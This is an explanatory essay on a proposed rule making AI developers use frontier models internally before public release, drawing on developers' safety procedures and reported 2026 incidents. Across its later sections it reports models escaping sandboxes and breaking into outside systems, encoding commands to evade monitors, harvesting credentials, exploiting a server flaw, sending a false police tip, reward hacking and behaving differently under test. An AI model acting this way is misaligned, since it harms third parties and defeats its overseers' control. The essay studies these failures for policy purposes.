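# Should AI developers be required to use frontier systems internally before releasing them?

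## What would an internal-use requirement demand?

An internal-use requirement would oblige AI developers to use each new frontier model within their own company for a set period before releasing it to anyone outside. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those sold by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws usually define them by the amount of computing power used in training. Large developers already tend to use their models before the public does, so the rule would make an existing practice mandatory. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). How much the rule would change depends on when in a model's life it says the obligation starts and stops.

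### From training to the public

Take an invented model, Heron, from an invented company, Larch, with 3,000 employees.

Larch trains Heron over the winter and finishes on 1 March. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Heron has already been active by then, because in much of modern training a model attempts tasks, runs code and learns from the score.

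During March, forty researchers work with Heron in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. They are trying to find out what it can do and whether it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its users intended.

On 1 April Larch opens Heron to all its staff. Engineers use it to write production code, lawyers use it to read contracts, and the research division uses it to work on Heron's successor. Using AI systems to develop better ones is called AI research automation. This stage is internal deployment, which most writers define in nearly the same way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*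 (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be doing real work, which separates internal deployment from development.

In May, Larch gives Heron to ten security firms so that they can look for holes in their own software. That is a limited external release: a chosen group outside the company gets the model before, or instead of, everybody else. In June comes public release, which can take the form of a product, a paid interface for programmers, or weights that anyone can download. Larch chooses a staged rollout. One subscriber in a hundred gets Heron in the first week, one in ten in the second, everyone in the third, and Larch can withdraw it at any step. (With downloadable weights it could not, since the copies would stay where they were.)

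Between April and June, Larch's employees have a better model than Larch's customers. This difference is the internal-public gap, and one can measure it in capability or in months. The essay *Model access for third parties* distinguishes one cause, "deployment lag", where the public gets the model late, from another, non-release, where the public never gets it.

Real developers draw the stages in much the same places. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The details here come from a Japanese news summary of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before moving up a stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and access limits that block or detect harmful use. OpenAI describes the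 step out of the sandbox as a major change in risk, because a model used by staff can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model for daily work, isolation offers little protection, and the company depends more on the model's own good behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring.

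Software companies have long called this kind of staff use dogfooding. In 1988 Paul Maritz, a manager at Microsoft, sent a colleague an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood", urging him to get more employees to use the company's networking product, and the phrase spread from there. It may date back to 1970s television advertisements in which the actor Lorne Greene fed Alpo to his own dogs. The best-known case is Windows NT. From 1991 more than 200 Microsoft developers had to work on computers running that day's version of the unfinished system, so anyone who broke it stopped colleagues from working and soon heard about the problem.

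### Three versions of the rule

"A set period" can mean a length of time, an amount of work, or a condition that the model has to reach. Each reading gives a different rule:

1. Minimum weeks. The developer may give no outsider access until a fixed number of weeks after it opened the model to staff for ordinary work.
2. Minimum use. The developer may give no outsider access until staff have put the model through a fixed quantity of ordinary work, which the rule could count in hours, tasks or active users.
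3. Exit criteria. The developer may give no outsider access until the model, in staff use, has met conditions that somebody fixed in advance, however long that takes.

Suppose the minimum is eight weeks. Larch gave Heron to its staff on 1 April, so it can't release Heron to anyone else before 27 May. Anyone who knows the two dates can check compliance. But the requirement sets no minimum amount of use, so light use by a few dozen staff over those eight weeks would satisfy it as well as heavy use by 3,000.

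A minimum amount of use would close that loophole, but it needs a unit. If each employee gives Heron five tasks a working day, Larch gets through 15,000 tasks a day and meets a quota of 600,000 in forty working days, again eight weeks. But if each employee runs twenty copies of Heron side by side, each doing five tasks a day, Larch meets the quota in two days. Use on this scale is plausible, since 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) work together on a single mathematical problem. A count of tasks therefore shows very little about how many kinds of work the model has done or how many different people have used it.

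Exit criteria set conditions for release rather than a fixed date. Larch might have to show thirty consecutive days of company-wide use in which Heron took no serious action without permission, and identify and fix the cause of every lesser incident. If all goes well, Larch can release Heron on 1 May. If Heron deletes a shared database without permission on 25 April, the thirty days start again and release slips to late May at the earliest. Someone has to decide which actions count as serious, and how much the rule constrains Larch depends heavily on whether that person works there. A legislator could also combine exit criteria with a minimum period, for example by requiring at least eight weeks of internal use and then more until the criteria are met.

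The versions differ most clearly when a problem interrupts internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. The company had given some staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long stretches. It saw failures that its tests had missed, paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and then restored limited access. Under a minimum-weeks rule, the pause would count toward the minimum unless the rule excluded it. Under a usage quota, the total would stop rising during the pause because nobody would be using the model. Under exit criteria, the failures that led to the pause would themselves block release.

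All three versions share some gaps that a drafter would have to fill.

An internal-use requirement would have to specify when the period begins. Forty researchers had access to Heron in a sandbox in March, and a developer eager to release would want those weeks to count. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, they probably would not, because Heron was not yet doing the company's work.

It also matters which version of Heron the staff use. Kwon and Casper note that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them permissions that no customer's copy would have. Eight weeks with that version would not test the product itself. OpenAI, by contrast, applies the same filters against cyberattack and bioweapon misuse to its staff's version as to the public's, according to 日本時事新聞. Internal systems also change constantly as engineers retrain and reconnect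 them, so the requirement would have to specify how large a change restarts the period. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also treats staff use of an already public model as internal use if their version has extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

The effect of an internal-use requirement depends on who counts as an outsider. Meta uses "internal deployment" only for models restricted to its own personnel, while another definition in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* allows a few external experts whom the company admits. Under Meta's definition, a strict requirement would keep Heron from the ten security firms and from independent safety testers until the internal-use period ended.

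The last point is a limit of the whole idea more than a gap in it. The requirement is a condition on release, so if Larch decides never to release Heron, the requirement doesn't apply, and Larch may use the model internally for as long as it likes.

### Has anyone proposed it?

No legislator, regulator or researcher seems to have proposed a compulsory period of internal use before release, in any of the three versions. Much has been written about rules for internal deployment, but nearly all of it treats internal use as a hazard to be controlled, whereas an internal-use requirement would treat it as a trial period that a model must complete.

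Stix and colleagues also address internal use, but they propose restricting it rather than requiring it. They want developers to test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own) before staff use it, to limit which employees get access, and to write a "system card", a document on the model's capabilities and safety measures, before internal deployment instead of at public release. Other papers focus on reporting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes that a developer write a risk report, including an argument that the model is safe to deploy, each time it brings a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing the model's capabilities, how the company uses it,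 its safety measures and who is in charge of it.

Two other proposals go further than paperwork. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government go to court to block or halt a system's development, internal deployment or external use if the government's other measures failed to prevent serious threats to the public. The LessWrong forum essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests that a company that deploys a model internally should have to serve the same model to researchers at rival companies, so that private use is no longer an advantage. This requirement would make a period of purely internal use impossible.

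The closest existing practice to such a requirement is probably OpenAI's procedure, in which staff use the model for real work and the company considers what it observes when deciding on release. Because this is company policy, OpenAI can change it.

### What the requirement is not

People easily confuse an internal-use requirement with three other practices that come between training and general use. Larch could apply all three to Heron without meeting the requirement.

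Safety testing by specialists is the practice most likely to be confused with internal use. In March a team of evaluators spends ten days asking Heron to write malicious code, help with a dangerous pathogen and escape from a mock-up of Larch's network, and then scores the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies commonly schedule such evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The specialists may come from outside the developer. The assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Evaluators choose tasks to test for particular dangers, while staff use the model for whatever their work requires. Heron could therefore pass every test before any employee had used it for real work,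 or 3,000 employees could use it for eight weeks without anyone asking it about pathogens.

In a government review, officials examine the model. Larch gives Heron to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, and waits for its findings. The review doesn't depend on whether Larch's own staff have used Heron. Reviews differ a lot in how much they bind developers. Quartz (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order calls for voluntary government access to models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory but would not let CAISI block deployment. Under that framework, the developer could deploy the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. An internal-use requirement set as a number of weeks would need someone to check the dates, but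 no official would have to examine Heron. A requirement with exit criteria would be more like a review, at least if a regulator judged whether Heron had met them.

A staged rollout begins when the internal period ends. The 1% of subscribers who get Heron in the first week of June are members of the public. They use it for purposes Larch did not choose, and some may mean harm. The term is also confusing because its meaning has changed. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studies the "staged release" of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which each stage released a more capable version. In a staged rollout now, the model stays the same and the number of users grows.

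### Two rival rules

Two other rules would put the obligation at a different point in the same sequence. The first would require Heron to pass a safety check, called a pre-internal assessment, before Larch's staff could use it for ordinary work. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for, at a minimum, tests of dangerous capabilities before internal use becomes widespread. The second would require Larch to release Heron publicly before using it for AI research, so customers would have Heron before Larch could use it to develop a successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours this rule at least for models that can do all or nearly all of that research themselves.

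## How long do developers already use models internally?

Staff at frontier developers usually have access to a new model for some weeks or months before the public does. It is hard to be much more exact because companies seldom publish the date when staff began using a model for real work.

### The dates on record

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says in a footnote that OpenAI spent six months on internal use and safety testing of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The footnote combines the two activities, so it's unclear how much of that time staff spent using the model for ordinary work. The guide says these periods have since become shorter, citing three weeks of safety testing of GPT-5 by contractors. That example doesn't support the claim, because three weeks is how long METR had access to GPT-5 before its release, and the guide itself says in another footnote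 that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

The case with the clearest dates is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan for a general commercial release. A later Anthropic model came in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) was correcting details in the system card for both configurations on 25 June, so they were probably released in June or earlier.

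The release dates of OpenAI's recent models are much clearer than the dates when employees began using them. *研究と実用化*, OpenAI's Japanese home page, lists a post on GPT-6 "for everyone" under 7 October 2026 and the introduction of GPT-6.1 Terra under 26 October. Some employees had access to a long-running model before 20 July, when OpenAI described pausing its internal use.

Google and Meta use advanced models internally. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so that METR could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. This shows that Google and Meta had the models by mid-March, but not when they first used them. xAI did not take part, and the table below omits it because no date is available. Dashes mark unclear dates.

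| Model | First internal use | Limited external release | Public release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before public release | — | March 2023 | *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* |
| GPT-5 | — | To METR, three weeks before public release | August 2025 | *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (early version) | 7 April 2026, to security partners | None planned | *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* |
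| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | — | — | Probably by June 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's unnamed long-running model | Before 20 July 2026 | — | — | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 | — | — | 7 October 2026 ("for everyone") | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | — | — | 26 October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google's and Meta's best internal models | By 16 March 2026 | To METR, February to March 2026 | — | METR |

Even the start dates are defined differently. Anthropic's date of 24 February is when an early version became available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dates Anthropic's internal models from when most employees could use them, which may be well after a pilot group first did. A rule requiring a minimum number of weeks of internal use would have to specify which definition applies.

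METR's dates are valuable because they cover models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent progress looks clearly faster once those models are counted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. An internal-use requirement would make developers disclose at least the dates, either publicly or to a regulator.

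### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the one case where it's possible to follow a model from the first check to the first outside user.

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of the model before staff could use it in agentic tools, which let a model run commands and take actions as well as answer questions. The company had never done such a review before an internal deployment. According to *Section 4a* of an online summary of the system card, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about twelve lines of assessment in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic gave staff the early version.

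The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring staff use. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses the review in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and points out that the long, networked runs that worried Anthropic were hard to test under pressure. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic calls the final version "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

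Staff therefore used a series of versions over the six weeks between 24 February and 7 April. They had used the version that the partners received for less than six weeks, perhaps much less.

An eight-week minimum would have prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to anyone outside the company before 21 April, two weeks later than it did. Security specialists who wanted the model to find and repair holes in important software would have lost two weeks of repairs. If the rule had also restarted the eight weeks after every large change to the model, the date would have slipped further. Anthropic would then also have had a reason to put off improving the model, which seems to me the more serious defect.

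Anthropic still has no plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. According to Section 1 of the same online summary, Anthropic chose this restriction, which did not follow from its scaling policy.

### What a model must pass before staff may use it

OpenAI's procedure of November 2026 is the easiest to follow step by step. The company tightened it after a research model broke out of isolation in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In 日本時事新聞's account, a model on its way to OpenAI's staff goes through roughly the following:

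1. During research, it stays behind three barriers. A sandbox limits its permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its own strongest models try to break through.
2. Before it leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment. Some tests look for particular failures, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay past sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in realistic work.
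3. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing anything down.
4. OpenAI installs the misuse filters. By default, staff who use Codex must also run a tool called Auto-Review, which judges potentially risky operations and sends them back to the user.
5. Once staff have the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does, looking especially for attempts to move data out of the company or send confidential information to places without permission.

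A model moves up a stage by passing a review, so OpenAI has in effect adopted exit criteria, and the company itself judges whether a model meets them.

A second set of conditions depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for one with "Critical" capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating in September 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs serious safeguards before internal use begins.

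OpenAI now wants the check to happen even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

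Anthropic plans to improve its alignment review of Mythos Preview and repeat it for later models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 on the day Mythos Preview went to staff, addresses internal models through published risk reports. These reports cover every public model, but an internal one only when Anthropic determines that it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. If Anthropic publishes no report on an internal model, outsiders can't tell whether it judged such a model safe or had none.

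Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on "Critical Capability Levels", which METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies describes as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The levels cover misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment. Evaluators check whether a model is approaching a level, and if it is, the company applies mitigations. For staff use, the framework gives illustrative mitigations for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. A model well below the levels seems to face no comparable requirement before Google's employees start using it.

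### What it must pass before release

The list grows longer before release, since strangers will use the model and some will try to make it do harm.

At OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, the model goes through further alignment and safety evaluations. For the most advanced models, an automated system attacks the safeguards to check that they hold, and OpenAI publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal deployment and looks for changes in the model's behaviour. Staff use bears directly on release in this last step, which is the part of the procedure that an internal-use requirement would make compulsory.

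OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for legal compliance, adds estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. OpenAI's work on manipulation risk is still at an early stage.

Anthropic uses staff experience similarly. Its system card for Mythos Preview includes casual reports from pilot users and automated monitoring results among the evidence for its alignment assessment. Google DeepMind treats reaching a capability level without adequate mitigations as a reason to halt deployment.

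Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack. If the risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it, the company commits to stopping development. The framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so if an agent deleted Meta's own files, that would not obviously count against releasing it. xAI's framework does cover loss of control, and sets numerical thresholds that the company "may utilize". In METR's comparison, xAI is not among the nine developers with commitments on when and how often to evaluate a model.

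METR identifies nine common elements in these policies, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. A minimum period of staff use is not one of them. Even the developers that rely heavily on internal use have not promised that it will last any particular length of time.

### What companies have actually done

Written policies go out of date. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

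The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership decide whether to adopt the safeguards that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result, but it's hard to tell from the framework alone whether the committee would ever block a product.

During the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had many other times asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, treats the testimony as limited evidence that the committee does its job. The testimony is better evidence than a policy document because Kolter was describing what had happened, but two formal requests reveal little about how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found.

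In 2026, OpenAI withdrew staff access to the long-running model when new failures appeared, paused some of its training, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Anthropic did more with Mythos Preview than its policy required. Both companies made these decisions voluntarily, and both publish a lot about themselves.

There is less evidence about other developers. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies, and four joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not kept their promise. None of the twelve policies came from a Chinese developer, although Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models.

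Internal use before release matters most for developers that publish weights. They can't recall the copies, so staff use is one of their last chances to find a fault while they can still fix it everywhere. The case for requiring a period of internal use is therefore strongest for these developers, though the least is known about their current practices.

At the other extreme, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that some models may never reach the public, and gives Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has no product, as an example. A requirement to use models internally before release would not affect a company that releases nothing.

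### What sets the length

Testing takes up part of the time. Anthropic's first check on Mythos Preview took a day, but outside evaluators need longer. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, and its assessment of the four companies' internal agents took a month. Some of this work can happen while staff are using the model, so the total time isn't simply the sum of these periods.

Fixing the problems that tests find probably takes longer, and nobody can schedule it in advance. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI needed another two weeks to settle the rating, which then required stronger safeguards. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements vary with the level of risk it sees. A fixed number of weeks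 would instead hold back a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

A shortage of chips could also be enough to keep a finished model internal, since serving a few thousand employees takes far fewer chips than serving hundreds of millions of customers. Safety work uses some of the same chips, because monitoring every action of every internal model takes computing power. Government requests to see a model before release can delay it further.

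Competition can either shorten or lengthen the period of internal use. Releasing first wins customers, which is a reason to keep the period short. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* predicts that companies will grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because rivals could use them too. A developer in that position would willingly comply with a minimum period and then keep the model internal for much longer.

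OpenAI has complained about the first kind of pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports the company's argument that a developer holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI described its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. It proposes shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. By the same reasoning, a requirement can help even where companies already use their models internally before release. A developer that wanted two more weeks to fix a fault could take them without worrying that a rival would use the time to get ahead, provided that the rule also bound the rival and that the fault needed roughly two weeks to fix.

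## Which failures does internal use reveal?

The case for making internal use compulsory starts from the idea that work exposes faults that tests don't. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Some failures appear only when a model does real work.
2. If staff use the model before customers do, staff meet those failures first.
3. A developer that finds a fault while the model is still inside the company can repair it or call off the release.
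4. Competition tempts developers to cut this period short or skip it.
5. So the law should require it.

Using a model for real work reveals failures that tests miss. But monitoring software and searches of old logs found most of the recent failures on record, sometimes months after they happened, while employees using the model found far fewer.

### What real work adds to a test

A test contains only what its author put into it. Real offices are full of stray passwords, but if an evaluator builds a mock-up of Larch's network without any, the test won't show what Heron does with one. When Anthropic piloted Claude Opus 4.6 internally, it saw "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A token is a string of characters that lets a program into a system, as a password does for a person.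 In rare cases the model also sent unauthorised emails to get a task done.

Internal use also creates situations that no evaluator would think of. At OpenAI, a coding agent received hundreds of requests in a row for the time, apparently from an automated loop. The agent eventually started replying with its own instructions, including a command to delete the folder where a computer keeps its login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion.

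Long tasks are also harder to test, because a model that works for a whole day takes many steps, each depending on the ones before, and evaluators can check only a few of the possible sequences. This is probably part of why OpenAI's tests missed the failures that later led the company to withdraw its long-running model from staff.

Employees are also unusually well placed to notice when a system does something it shouldn't. An engineer who asked Heron to fix a billing bug, and finds that it also changed a database's settings, knows that the task gave it no reason to do so, while a customer who has never seen the code might not. The company can also log everything its employees' agents do, including their reasoning and every command, but contracts and privacy law usually limit what it may read of its customers' sessions.

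Models can also often tell a test from a real task. In a study by Apollo Research and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, described by The Decoder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 at making this distinction when working as an agent, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This matters if the model then behaves differently. Upstox reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 generally complied more closely with safety expectations once it suspected a test. Anthropic replied that it also studies the model's real behaviour in pilot deployments and doesn't think the effect is hiding important problems. Internal use helps here because staff give the model real tasks, such as a bug they want fixed.

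Developers can get some of this realism without further use by staff. OpenAI's models were less likely to recognise tests that the company had built from past conversations. But an old session can't show what a new model would have found by looking where its predecessor didn't.

Some failures are so rare that tests will probably miss them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of online notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, lists rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring. The model got around a restriction in fewer than one completion (a single response) in 10,000, and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than one in 500,000. If a failure has probability p on each try, the chance that it happens at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Heron has a fault that appears once in 500,000 tasks. A set of 2,000 tests has a 0.4% chance of revealing it. If Larch's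 3,000 employees each use Heron for five tasks a day, they complete 600,000 tasks in eight weeks and have a 70% chance of encountering the fault.

Staff use isn't the only source of volume, though. When Anthropic looked for incidents in the summer of 2026, it searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and testing. Staff use adds variety, because nobody designed those tasks as tests. The 70% is also only the chance that the fault occurs, and someone still has to notice it.

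Internal use may also miss the failures that tests miss. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. Eight weeks of internal use for tasks such as reading contracts and fixing bugs would therefore probably not have exposed it.

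### Who notices

In March 2026, OpenAI published findings from five months of monitoring its own coding agents across tens of millions of sessions, according to the technology news site IT Brief Australia. Another model read the sessions, including the agents' reasoning and commands, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents encoding their commands to avoid detection, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

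About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts. Many of those came from OpenAI's own testers, who were deliberately provoking the agents. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

Ordinary use produced many of the failures, but the monitor flagged all the odd behaviour that employees reported through their own channels, and more. This is a fairly easy test for a monitor to pass, since an agent that hid its actions well would probably fool the employees too. The result still counts against any version of the rule that relies on staff to spot problems. OpenAI was also watching many agents over many months rather than one model awaiting release, so the figures don't measure how many faults it caught before customers could encounter them.

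The alerts came after the agents had acted, whereas OpenAI's newer Auto-Review tool checks risky operations beforehand.

The early versions of Mythos Preview are a better example of internal use revealing a failure before release. The model passed Anthropic's 24-hour review and then behaved recklessly in some staff sessions. For example, Anthropic has reported that the model used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. The company learned how the model behaved in staff use mainly from automated monitoring, within the six weeks before partners received an improved version. In coding tests where evaluators wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

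Developers can also discover failures very late, as Anthropic did in several of the cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July, when an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip.

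Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 or 8 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

A planned test caused this failure, and Anthropic discovered it long afterwards. No employee found it during ordinary work. An internal-use requirement also would not have kept it from the public, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

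At least one of the other cases did come from ordinary work. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and ran database searches for which the agency normally charges. During a scientific analysis, Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's server, so it found a flaw in a script there and used it to run its own commands. Anthropic calls it "persistence" when a model works around an obstacle at which it should stop. Staff can easily overlook persistence because it tends to produce the result they wanted, which gives them little reason to ask how the model got it.

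*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases surfaced in a review of transcripts that Anthropic began in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests and then at other runs with internet access, and by October it was still scanning its staff's own use. It did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often such incidents happen. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which tests AI models, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure and said it underscored the need for independent verification.

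Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. One of the four cybersecurity break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic found it only after going back in August for transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's monitoring of internal agents had left a gap around evaluations, most of which it had checked only by sampling transcripts afterwards. Reading transcripts isn't always enough either. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the worst break-in, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as a simulation.

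Anthropic changed its practices. By the end of August it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. In October it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new blocking software was reliable. In Anthropic's tests, the software stopped every case in the October report.

### Finding a fault and acting on it

Before release, a developer can still make repairs that would be difficult or impossible later. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This was a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model, losing only three days of training, and changed the tasks that had taught it the habit. The company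 found the problem by monitoring training, not through staff use.

Other repairs took longer and worked less well. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for faults. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. Newer models have improved but are still not safe. In a simulated exercise based on the break-ins, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

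A company can also hear about faults from its own staff and release the product anyway. Google did this in March 2023 with Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT. It had asked employees across the company to try the chatbot, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thanked 80,000 of them for helping to test it. A month after the launch, Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard a pathological liar. Another had written that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had posted a plea not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

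According to Bloomberg, Google's head of AI governance then overruled a risk assessment by members of her team that found Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to a wider group, and that this group had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra guardrails.

Ordinary use revealed Bard's faults within weeks. They were easy to notice that way, because anyone who knows something about flying can recognise bad advice on landing a plane. Today's agents can give a correct answer but cause damage in the steps leading to it, which the user isn't watching. Bard is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to warnings than of how well staff would detect the failures of 2026 systems.

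On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI found these problems through planned tests. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

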